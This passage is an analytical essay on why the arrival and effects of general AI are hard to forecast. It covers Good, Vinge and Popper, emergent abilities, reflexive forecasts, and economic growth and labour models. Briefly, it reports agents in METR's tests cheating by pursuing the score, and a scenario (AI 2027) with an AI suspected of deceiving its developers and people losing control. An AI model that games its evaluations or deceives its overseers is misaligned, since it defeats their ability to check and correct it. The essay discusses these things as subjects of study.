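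The correct forecasts about GDP and jobs may not reflect much understanding. Large economies seldom change course within two years, and in the 2022 tournament a rule that assumed no change was hard to beat. Many forecasters had also expected slower AI progress. If they predicted small economic effects for that reason, their correct forecasts rested on a wrong premise and don't show that they know how much a given advance in AI changes the economy. Brooks would expect a long delay in any case, because he thinks a technology needs more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape an economy. He thinks software spreads faster but still usually takes 20 years or more.

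## Why a more capable intelligence is hard to predict in principle

Longer track records and better measurements would improve many forecasts about AI. But according to several arguments, most of which predate chatbots, part of the difficulty would remain. These arguments rule out much less than people sometimes think.

### Good and Vinge on machines that outthink people

The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. His argument has two premises:

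1. An ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.

Such a machine could therefore design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He predicted that this would transform society "in an unimaginable way" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

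Good's premises support his claim that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. An intelligence explosion also requires each generation of machines to improve on the last by enough to sustain the process, an assumption economists study with feedback equations. Calling the result "unimaginable" requires another assumption, because a very fast process can still have a predictable result. Good's definition also covers only intellectual work, so even if a machine designed a better robot in an afternoon, a factory would still have to build it.

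In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued by analogy that machines able to try out possibilities much faster than people would be as different from us as we are from animals. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection allows, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. Vinge concluded that existing models of the world would stop working once such machines existed, and he called this point the Singularity. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed it first, because they increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future".

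The analogy is a reason to expect fast and strange change, but it doesn't show that the change would be entirely unpredictable. Vinge himself described what might lie behind the wall, including minds that copy and merge parts of themselves. He also expected to see signs of its approach, such as the automation of higher and higher-level jobs. Most dates in surveys and on forecasting platforms are for AI that matches or somewhat exceeds people, so they fall before his wall or close to it.

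Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. One works like a human mind but faster. If it ran a million times faster, it would do 114 years of thinking in an hour. Nobody could keep up with its reasoning, though a person with unlimited patience could check the steps afterwards. The other kind is qualitatively better. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind would ever reach a human insight, however fast it ran, and people might be just as unable to reach the insights of this second kind of mind.

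### Vinge's Principle

Neither essay contains the argument that people now most often associate with Vinge, that anyone who could predict a smarter agent would be just as smart. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, sets it out using the chess computer Deep Blue:

1. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play those moves yourself.
2. You would then play as well as Deep Blue.
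3. You don't play as well as Deep Blue.

Anyone who could predict a better chess player's every move could play equally well by making the same moves. Deep Blue's programmers therefore gave up the ability to foresee its every move when they built a program that played better than they did.

In a comment on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a reader objects that someone bad at chess could find Deep Blue's exact move by doing all its calculations on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one a second would need more than 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes of its search. The principle therefore limits what a weaker player can predict in a reasonable time, but it doesn't rule out predicting the move by running the program. AI developers can easily do this by running a copy of a model on test cases before release, though the results are informative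 only if the tests resemble the situations the model will later encounter.

The first premise also assumes that anyone who knows the right move can make it. This is true in chess but not of physical skills. An engineer might predict the path of a racing drone to within a few centimetres and still be unable to fly it. A robot might therefore be unpredictable if it makes better choices than we do, but not just because it has superhuman strength or dexterity.

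A more capable agent's choices can still be predictable when the task is simple. *Vingean uncertainty* makes an exception for closed domains in which people already know the best play. Much physical work is close to this, since there are only so many sensible ways to stack boxes. For such jobs, greater ability makes a robot easier to predict, because failures are hard to foresee and a robot that succeeds at 99.99% of its steps has far fewer of them than one that succeeds at 90%.

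### Predicting the winner without the moves

Chess also shows what people can know about a stronger player. Under the Elo system, which rates players by their results, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 400 points gives 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. A spectator who knows only the ratings can use this formula without understanding any of the moves. The forecast is much weaker when the players are close. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*. That is 58% of the points, about what a lead of 60 would give.

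*Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to show that predicting a program's moves is different from predicting whether it will win. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you give each a 5% chance. An imaginary program, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random using your percentages. On any single turn you would make the same forecast for both programs, yet you would expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A strange move by RandomBlue is probably a mistake, but one by Deep Blue probably means it has found something you missed.

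All this depends on knowing that Deep Blue's programmers built it to win. Suppose you are 90% sure that a chess program's developers trained it to win, and think there is a 10% chance that they trained it to lose. If the program achieves its aim in a share s of its games, and no game is drawn, the chance that it wins is

0.9 × s + 0.1 × (1 − s)

At s = 99%, this comes to 89%. The chance never exceeds 90%, however good the program gets, because the other 10% is doubt about its goal.

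AI agents are in a similar position. Nobody writes a language model's goals into its code, and more than one goal can fit the scores it received in training. The agents that cheated in METR's tests behaved as if their goal was the score, and people noticed because they could inspect the runs. Two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every test might still lead to different behaviour in an untested situation, and a more capable system with the unintended goal would then pursue it more effectively.

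Some things would still be predictable. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of people finding a huge alien machine. They could tell from its metal pipes and superconducting cables that it moved energy efficiently and that someone had designed it well, without knowing its purpose. Many different goals require energy, materials and information, so an observer can expect a capable system to seek them. But the observer couldn't tell from this what the system would use them for, which would determine most of the consequences.

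### Popper on knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), directed at Marxism and other theories that claimed to have found laws of history:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow.
3. So no scientific method can predict the course of history.

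Popper thought the second premise was nearly obvious, because we cannot discover tomorrow what we already know today. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* notes that he did not regard this as a proof. In 1982 he published a longer argument, intended as a proof that no predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can scientifically predict its own future results. If he is right, a superhuman AI could not predict its own discoveries either.

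Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, an essay from a free-market institute, objects that Popper's argument is true only by definition. A professor can truthfully tell a class that they can't know the answers to the questions they can't answer, but this doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Popper likewise defines future knowledge as whatever we don't know now, which can't establish how much of it there will be. The essay accepts that there will probably be a lot, but bases this on past experience rather than logic.

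A narrower objection, and one that matters more for AI, is that people can often predict that a discovery will come without knowing what it will contain. Mises Wire mentions that some people at the start of the twentieth century expected television without knowing how to build a set. LEAP's panelists could likewise put a probability on AI helping to solve a famous mathematical problem without knowing the solution. Forecasting when general AI will arrive is the same kind of prediction, so Popper's argument doesn't rule it out. The argument is stronger against detailed accounts of what would follow, because those depend on what the new systems discover.

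Popper wrote that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only so far as new knowledge influences them. Conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow", remain possible. He also explained, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, that astronomers can predict eclipses without conditions because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, while modern society is none of these.

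Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, while a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change. METR's doubling time is a trend, so a forecaster who extends it is also predicting the spending, chips and research methods behind it. He accepted that trends can still be useful in practice.

This problem would exist even if machines were no smarter than people, but AI could make it worse by speeding up research. If AI quadrupled the pace, 20 years of discoveries would arrive in five, and a detailed forecast would go out of date four times as fast.

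### Smooth training curves and sudden abilities

Scaling laws let developers predict a language model's average error before they train it. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that developers can't infer from that error what the model will be able to do. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion weights was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time.

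Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied that such abilities may seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score the models. As Sarma and colleagues summarise the dispute, scores jump sharply when researchers mark each answer right or wrong, but improve steadily when they use the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

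The formula for a robot's chance of finishing a job without an error also shows how this can happen. A model that gets each token right with probability p gets a ten-token answer entirely right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises in equal steps from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, so the ability seems to appear suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation gives forecasters something to extrapolate, accuracy per token, but forecasting is still difficult in practice. Customers usually need the whole answer to be right, and a small error in predicting accuracy per token becomes a large error in predicting how often whole answers are right. If a developer predicts 99% accuracy per token on a 100-token task, and the true value turns out to be between 98.5% and 99.5%, the success rate could be anywhere from 22% to 61%.

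According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and its pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. The report also describes a test on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. So at least one ability was not predictable in advance, and developers could attempt such predictions only for abilities they already had a test for.

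Abilities can also change after training. For example, Robocurve's better tools made a language model more successful at controlling robot arms, even though the model itself was unchanged. Even a perfect forecast based on training error would not have predicted this improvement.

Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence to come from training runs costing $10 billion or more. They would look at whether the resulting models improve on unfamiliar problems as well as on benchmarks. Progress would still be hard to interpret, because a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be close to general AI or far from it, depending on what the other 20% require. If much of that 20% is physical work, the rate of progress on the first 80% may be a poor guide to how quickly the rest will follow.

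### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast about AI can change the outcome. This feedback is called reflexivity. Forecasting an early date may attract investors and researchers and so speed up the work, but it may also alarm governments into slowing it down.

Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was growing at a regular rate. The American semiconductor industry then built its technology roadmaps around that rate, and companies worked to keep up because they expected their rivals to. Moore later called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

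In October 2026, Demis Hassabis acknowledged that he had chosen some of his urgent language to make people take AI more seriously. This is good evidence that a leading forecaster was trying to influence events, though it doesn't show that he succeeded. If governments respond with rules that delay AGI into the 2030s, his forecast that AGI was two to three years away will look wrong partly because people listened to it.

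Reflexivity doesn't always make accurate forecasts impossible. Suppose that AGI would arrive in 2040 if everyone expected it in 2050, and that each year taken off the expected date attracts enough money to bring the arrival forward by six months:

arrival = 2040 − 0.5 × (2050 − published date)

Publishing a forecast of when general AI will arrive can change the arrival date. In a hypothetical case, a forecast of 2030 would be right because it would attract just enough investment to make it true, while a forecast of 2050 would be wrong by ten years.

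Other reactions make every published date wrong. Suppose governments halt the largest training runs if the published date is before 2035, which delays AGI until 2045. If the date is 2035 or later, they do nothing and AGI arrives in 2030. A forecaster could still be right by keeping a forecast of 2030 private, or by publishing both dates with their conditions, so the obstacle is the reaction to a single public date and not a lack of knowledge.

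Agreement between surveys, markets and models is weaker evidence of where AI is heading than it looks, because investors who have read the forecasts are not an independent check on them. In their review, Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as a highly robust signal and treat this agreement as further support. But they also write that optimistic forecasts attract funding and that forecasters and laboratories share social networks.

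### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time wide use has revealed the harm, businesses, habits and laws have usually formed around the technology, making it slow and expensive to change.

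The dilemma is less severe when people can learn more from limited use. They have learned a lot from Waymo's taxis, since a fleet of only a few thousand cars revealed both a crash rate and a large share of empty miles. But no small trial can show how those empty miles would affect traffic if most people travelled this way, or whether cities would cut their bus services. Such effects appear only at scale, and rebuilding a bus network would be much harder than updating Waymo's software.

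General AI makes small trials less informative, because its users can keep giving it new jobs. A year of safe parcel sorting is weak evidence of how the same robot would affect a nursing home. Some releases also can't be undone. A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall the copies of a model's weights once it has published them.

Popper recommended changing society in small steps, each with a specific goal, so that people can notice unintended effects and correct them. Collingridge's dilemma shows that this approach works only if the effects appear while correction is still practical. Choosing policies that keep correction practical is part of the wider problem of acting under deep uncertainty.

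### What stays predictable

Physical limits certainly apply to any system, however intelligent, but they often leave too many outcomes possible to answer the questions people care about. A billion humanoid robots using an average of 200 watts each would need 200 gigawatts, or about 6% of the world's current electricity generation. Energy alone therefore neither rules out Elon Musk's billion robots nor makes them likely. Forecasters can learn more from the factories that must be built first, because factories take years to build and outsiders can count them.

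Even firm forecasts of the resources needed for training can be a poor guide to AI progress. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power as highly robust because they follow from the economics of hardware, but more computing power doesn't guarantee new abilities. They also cite an estimate that language models will use up the available stock of high-quality public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. That forecast is fairly firm, but it doesn't reliably show when progress will slow, because developers may find substitutes such as AI-generated text.

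Broad incentives are predictable too. Vinge argued in 1993 that automation gives such a large economic and military advantage that a law against it would only ensure that someone else developed it first. His claim about the advantage has held up well, as the growth in AI spending shows. His claim about bans is too strong as a general rule, since most countries have refrained from developing biological weapons, although AI is far more profitable and would be harder to give up.

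Some people who take superhuman AI very seriously object to the word "unpredictable". *Vingean uncertainty* rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own. Someone who thinks the effects of general AI are wholly unknowable also can't be confident that they will be disastrous, or wonderful. Either claim requires a premise about the system's goals, its resources or the people who control it, which others can then examine. If adoption is slow, as some economists expect, people will also see many of the effects while they are still small.

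## Why economic models of general AI disagree

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ran one model of the American economy with two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In the first version, machines improved relative to workers at the pace they have kept across private business since 1950, and economic growth rose from about 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. In the second, all machines improved as fast as those in the computer industry, and income became infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always needed people.

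No real economy can have infinite income, so a result like this means that growth speeds up until the equations stop applying. The two versions share those equations, and many economists who disagree about general AI use broadly the same ones. Much of their disagreement is about how much AI would gain from doing its own research and how far output depends on work that machines can't yet do, and nobody has measured either well.

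### AI that improves its own software

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a developer gets from a fixed stock of chips. Let R be all the research done so far. The returns to research, r, are the number of times S doubles when R doubles:

S = R^r

Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as efficient does twice as much of it each month. Each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but AI gets through that research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

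2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, small changes in r make a large difference:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | about 2 months | 38 months |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | about 29 months | 148 months |

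Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1.2, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 55 months, which is the intelligence explosion Good predicted. At r = 0.8, AI still improves itself, but progress slows because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

### Estimates of the returns to research

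In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate r at about 1, which is on the boundary. If progress has been steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the estimates they use, software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

Other published estimates would put r well above or below 1. In one study they cite, efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year in the first stage of training large models, while in another it grows tenfold a year across the whole training process. If research effort triples every year, these growth rates give an r of 0.83 and 2.1, and ten doublings would take ten years and 19 months, respectively. Research effort may also be growing more than threefold a year, which would lower r. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of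 its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The simple derivation also assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate how much today's AI systems contribute, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If r is 1, the loop can sustain an acceleration only if a 4.5-point gain is enough to double research productivity, or roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

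Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at about 9% per index point. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points. The engineers probably overestimated their gain, so the true figure is probably below 9%. But 9% is an average over the period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

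Another criticism is that some models treat more research as equivalent to better research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. If that is wrong, AI must become not just cheaper to run but also able to do the parts of research that only the best people can do now.

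### Chips, experiments and uneven progress

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If AI produced ideas a hundred times faster with the same number of chips, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested. Efforts to measure how far extra researchers can make up for missing chips have been inconclusive.

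In Benjamin Jones's (2025) model of research, the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Suppose AI instantly finishes the tasks that used to take 90% of a project's time, and the other tasks take as long as before. The project then takes a tenth of the time, and even a perfect AI can't shorten it further without taking over some of the remaining tasks.

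Software development can also have bottlenecks. If a training run uses half its computing power on each of two necessary processes, and AI eliminates the computing needed for one of them, the run still needs half as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to cause "growth spurts" that end when the part AI hasn't improved becomes the bottleneck. They also think that AI could improve quickly at AI research, programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, while improving less at most other work. A feedback loop confined to those fields would speed up AI development but might hardly affect the wider economy.

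On the other hand, AI companies can use their revenue to buy more chips, which creates a second loop. The research organisation Forethought distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own progress after research is automated. Its subjective odds that each would be enough by itself to sustain an acceleration are about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines research and economic loops in a simple simulation. In this simulation, automating software research fully and other sectors by only 5% led to infinite growth within six years.

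Their result is hard to compare with the 9% estimate because it assumes that AI already does all software research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether present systems are capable enough to reach that point without increasing inputs. Making more chips also requires people or machines to build factories and power stations, so the speed of that loop depends on physical work.

### Why robots matter for output

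The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input to production can replace another. Suppose an economy needs mental work M and physical work P, with equal weight:

output = [½ M^ρ + ½ P^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Output is 2 / (1/M + 1/P) at σ = 0.5 and √(M × P) at σ = 1. Mental and physical work each start at one unit, so output also starts at one. The table shows how many times larger output becomes when AI multiplies mental work by 1,000, depending on what happens to physical work.

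| Physical work | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.3 | 2.0 | 32 |
| Doubled | 2.7 | 4.0 | 45 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 13 | 20 | 100 |

At σ = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in mental work only doubles output, because there are no more builders to carry out the new designs and no more nurses to give the new treatments. If physical work then increases tenfold, output rises another tenfold. At σ = 1, the same increase in mental work could make the economy 32 times as large, even without robots. Two people may therefore agree completely about what AI can do, yet disagree about whether AI without robots would bring little growth or enormous growth.

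Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 and call the tasks that slow down the rest "weak links". They estimate that mental work accounts for about a third of American GDP. If machines did all of it with infinite productivity, output would rise by only 18%. At an elasticity of 0.5 output would rise by half, at 0.75 it would more than triple, and at 1 the increase would have no limit. Their examples of tasks that people may keep for decades mostly require a body as well as judgement, and include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

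In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones offers computers as a precedent. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to compute. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to this assumption about weak links.

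The 18% figure probably understates the long-run gain. The calculation keeps all other work fixed, but people who lost desk jobs could move into physical or caring work, as in the second row of the table. The calculation also leaves out new ideas, which Jones and Tonetti include in their full simulation. Even in that simulation, if machines improve only at their historical pace, income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

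### Robots that build robots

If robots could do all physical work, including building more robots, people would no longer limit production. At present, a factory owner who doubles the number of machines without hiring anyone usually gets less than double the output. Robots that also do the workers' jobs would remove that limit, and the economy would grow at the rate

(share of output invested) × (yearly output per dollar of machines) − (share of machines that wear out)

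As an illustration, suppose a dollar of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, the economy invests 20% of its output, and 5% of machines wear out each year. Growth is then 3% a year. If a dollar of machines instead produces a dollar of output a year and the economy invests half its output, growth is 45%. Self-replication therefore doesn't guarantee explosive growth, because the speed depends on how quickly machines pay for themselves.

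Trammell and Korinek review a wide range of growth models and find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically in all the main ones. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it. By this reasoning, robots that can run factories could matter more for growth than chatbots that can run laboratories.

The argument is most open to challenge where it assumes full automation. Suppose robots did 90% of the work that people now do to make a robot, from mining the ore to testing the hands. The same workforce could then make ten times as many robots, but after that, production could again grow only as fast as people increased their output on the remaining 10%. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if people permanently do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve.

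Natural resources could also become a weak link. If resources in fixed supply account for 5% of the economy's costs and σ is 0.5, output can never exceed 20 times its present level, however many robots there are. That limit would still allow extraordinary growth for years. Public opposition might stop growth much earlier. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance caused at least 20 American data centre projects to be cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Robots also need to improve considerably, since UBTECH's factory humanoids still worked at less than half of human speed in late 2025.

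### From 0.07 points a year to explosive growth

Daron Acemoglu of MIT made one of the lowest forecasts in 2024. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that he estimated AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, or about 0.7% in total over ten years. He based this on the tasks AI could already help with, and judged that most were worth little or that AI couldn't yet do them reliably. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his empirical choices and got about 0.7 points a year, ten times his estimate.

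Neither estimate describes an economy with general AI. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) assumes AI that can replace people in nearly all work. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if such AI exists. Acemoglu's estimate for existing tools and Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for general AI could both be right.

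Erdil and Besiroglu consider most objections unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but they find the possibility that automation will be slow among the more compelling. When tasks are hard to substitute, most of the gain in output comes from automating the last of them. At σ = 0.5, automating half of all tasks with infinite productivity doubles output, automating 90% raises it tenfold, and automating 99% raises it a hundredfold. A small effect on GDP today is therefore only weak evidence against explosive growth later. It isn't evidence for explosive growth either, because an economy in which the last tasks are never automated would look much the same at this stage.

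In Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, the share of tasks that are automated depends on how much computing power firms buy. Automation raises output, and the extra output pays for more chips. The model's results depend heavily on how much computing power full automation would take. Forecasters who think robots mainly lack data or good hands have reason to doubt that more chips alone could automate physical work.

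In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect change to be slower because people and organisations take time to adapt. They compare the spread of AI to the slow electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged. The large gains came only after they rearranged their factories around small motors on individual machines and changed how people worked.

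Sarma and colleagues' reasons for doubting this precedent apply mainly to desk work, and even a very capable AI would have to wait for permits, construction and customers' trust. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore disagree with Erdil and Besiroglu mostly about how long people take to put a new ability to use, and progress on benchmarks can't settle that question.

### What economists expect

The Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago tried to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the experts they invited completed it, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those who did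 not. Reweighting the economists' answers to correct for this changed the results little.

Participants gave forecasts overall and for three scenarios of what AI can do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI handles almost all five-day software jobs, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today.

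Economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance on average, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Every group's median forecast for growth up to 2030 was about 2.5% a year, a little above the 2% typical of official and private forecasts. If progress is rapid, the median forecast for annual growth in the late 2040s was 3.5% among economists, 4% among superforecasters and 5.3% among AI experts. By the economists' figures, GDP in 2050 would be 25% larger under rapid progress than in their overall forecast.

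This is a small effect for a scenario with something close to strong general AI by 2030. In models with full automation, machines like these could cause explosive growth. The economists most often explained the small effect by saying that adoption would be slow and uneven, as it was with electricity, cars and personal computers. Others mentioned limits on energy, chips and data centres, as well as ageing populations and trade wars. The economists were also much less certain about this scenario. The median economist gave a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would exceed 7% and a 10% chance that it would fall below 1%.

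Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds. The Anthropic survey of its staff and US workers suggested the opposite, but it compared two groups with very different expectations of AI. Among people who have studied the subject, most of the disagreement about growth might remain even with better forecasts of AI's abilities.

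### Jobs and wages

Karger and colleagues also asked about the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in the United States in early 2025. The median economist expects it to fall to 58.3% by 2050, partly because the population is ageing, and to 55% if AI progress is rapid. The gap between the slow and rapid scenarios is about 10 million jobs. Economists also see a roughly 14% chance that participation will fall below 45% under rapid progress, which would mean tens of millions more people neither working nor looking for work.

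Economists expect physical jobs to fare very differently. In the rapid scenario, skilled trades and industrial work shrink from about 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, while care and service work grows from 46% to 57%. Office work stays at around 20%. Robots in this scenario can help in any home, so economists seem to expect that people will still want human carers or that households will be slow to adopt robots.

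Wages depend on the same unknowns as output. Total pay is output multiplied by the share of it that goes to workers, and automation can raise output while lowering that share. Suppose workers' share falls from 60% to 10% and the number of workers stays the same. Average pay falls by a sixth if output rises fivefold, but rises by two-thirds if output rises tenfold. Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on natural resources and on the kind of technology people develop.

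Weak links can make the remaining human work very valuable. In the example with two kinds of work, an elasticity of 0.5 means that the economy doubles in size and physical workers receive nearly all its income, so their pay quadruples. Payments for mental work fall to 0.1% of income. Many office workers would then look for physical jobs, which would hold down pay for that work, and capable robots would remove the advantage. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, workers eventually receive almost all income if people permanently keep just 3% of tasks, but the owners of machines receive almost all of it if machines take over every task.

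So far the evidence on jobs is mixed. A study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In August 2026, the same economists reported that employment in this group was 19% below that of their peers. The original study also found that wages in the exposed occupations rose, which would make sense if firms were keeping fewer but more experienced workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline among young workers, but it was not linked to whether their employers had adopted AI, so something other than AI may have caused at least part of it.

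## Scenarios, conditional forecasts and planning exercises

Governments have to decide how many nurses to train and how many power stations to approve, even without a reliable date for general AI. Many planners therefore use scenarios, which describe several plausible futures. Scenario writers try to show how an outcome could come about and what people would then have to deal with, whereas forecasters try to estimate how likely it is.

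### How to build a set of scenarios

Scenario writers usually begin with a few very important questions that nobody can answer yet. For general AI, they might ask whether AI will be able to do most desk work by 2032, whether robots will be able to work in unfamiliar buildings, and whether firms will adopt new machines quickly. If each question has two possible answers, there are eight combinations.

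The writers then check whether each pair of answers is consistent. If they decide that robots could not cope with unfamiliar buildings unless AI had also mastered most desk work, they drop the two combinations in which robots can cope but AI has not mastered that work. This saves a lot of effort, but a wrong judgement removes a real possibility from the rest of the exercise.

They pick a few of the remaining combinations that differ from each other, and describe how the world gets from today to each one. Then they name early signs that would show which future is approaching. A useful sign appears in some of the futures but not in others. Better chatbots would appear in nearly all of them, so they would be little help in telling the futures apart. If robots began learning unfamiliar factory jobs in a week instead of several months, that would be evidence for the futures with capable robots.

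Britain's Government Office for Science followed much the same procedure in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The report updates a 2023 set of scenarios, for which the office consulted over 70 experts. The office began with five uncertainties, each with two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. Ruling out one pairing of extremes from two different uncertainties removes eight combinations, so a few such judgements can shorten the list quickly. The office cut the list to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

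### Three scenario projects and their robots

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story by the AI Futures Project. The team wrote one period, asked what would most likely happen next, and continued to the end, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. The story splits in late 2027, when a committee must decide whether an AI company should keep using a system that its researchers suspect of deceiving them. In one ending the company races on and people lose control, and in the other it slows down and people stay in control.

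In this scenario, AI first surpasses people at research, and only then, in 2028, designs robots and organises their mass production. This order follows from the belief that enough intelligence can quickly solve the problems of hardware and data. A reader who doubts that can still accept what the scenario predicts about AI research without accepting its predictions about robots.

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine specialists in AI and robotics and wrote four scenarios for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The scenarios, published in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, differ mainly in whether progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each comes with arguments for and against it and a historical precedent. The precedent for stalling is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at about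 500 knots.

The scenarios use a scale from 1 to 5 to rate AI on nine abilities, where 5 is roughly human level. Two of the abilities are physical, namely manipulating objects and acting independently in a natural environment. The scenarios also extrapolate the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, as METR's chart does. Each doubling of that length takes 30% longer than the last in the slow scenario and 10% less time in the fast one.

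| Scenario for mid-2030 | Software tasks | Tasks with a simulated robot arm | Score on both physical abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 4 hours | 3 minutes | 2 |
| Slows | 2 days | 1 hour | 2 |
| Continues | 24 days | 2 days | 3 |
| Accelerates | over a month | over a month | 4 |

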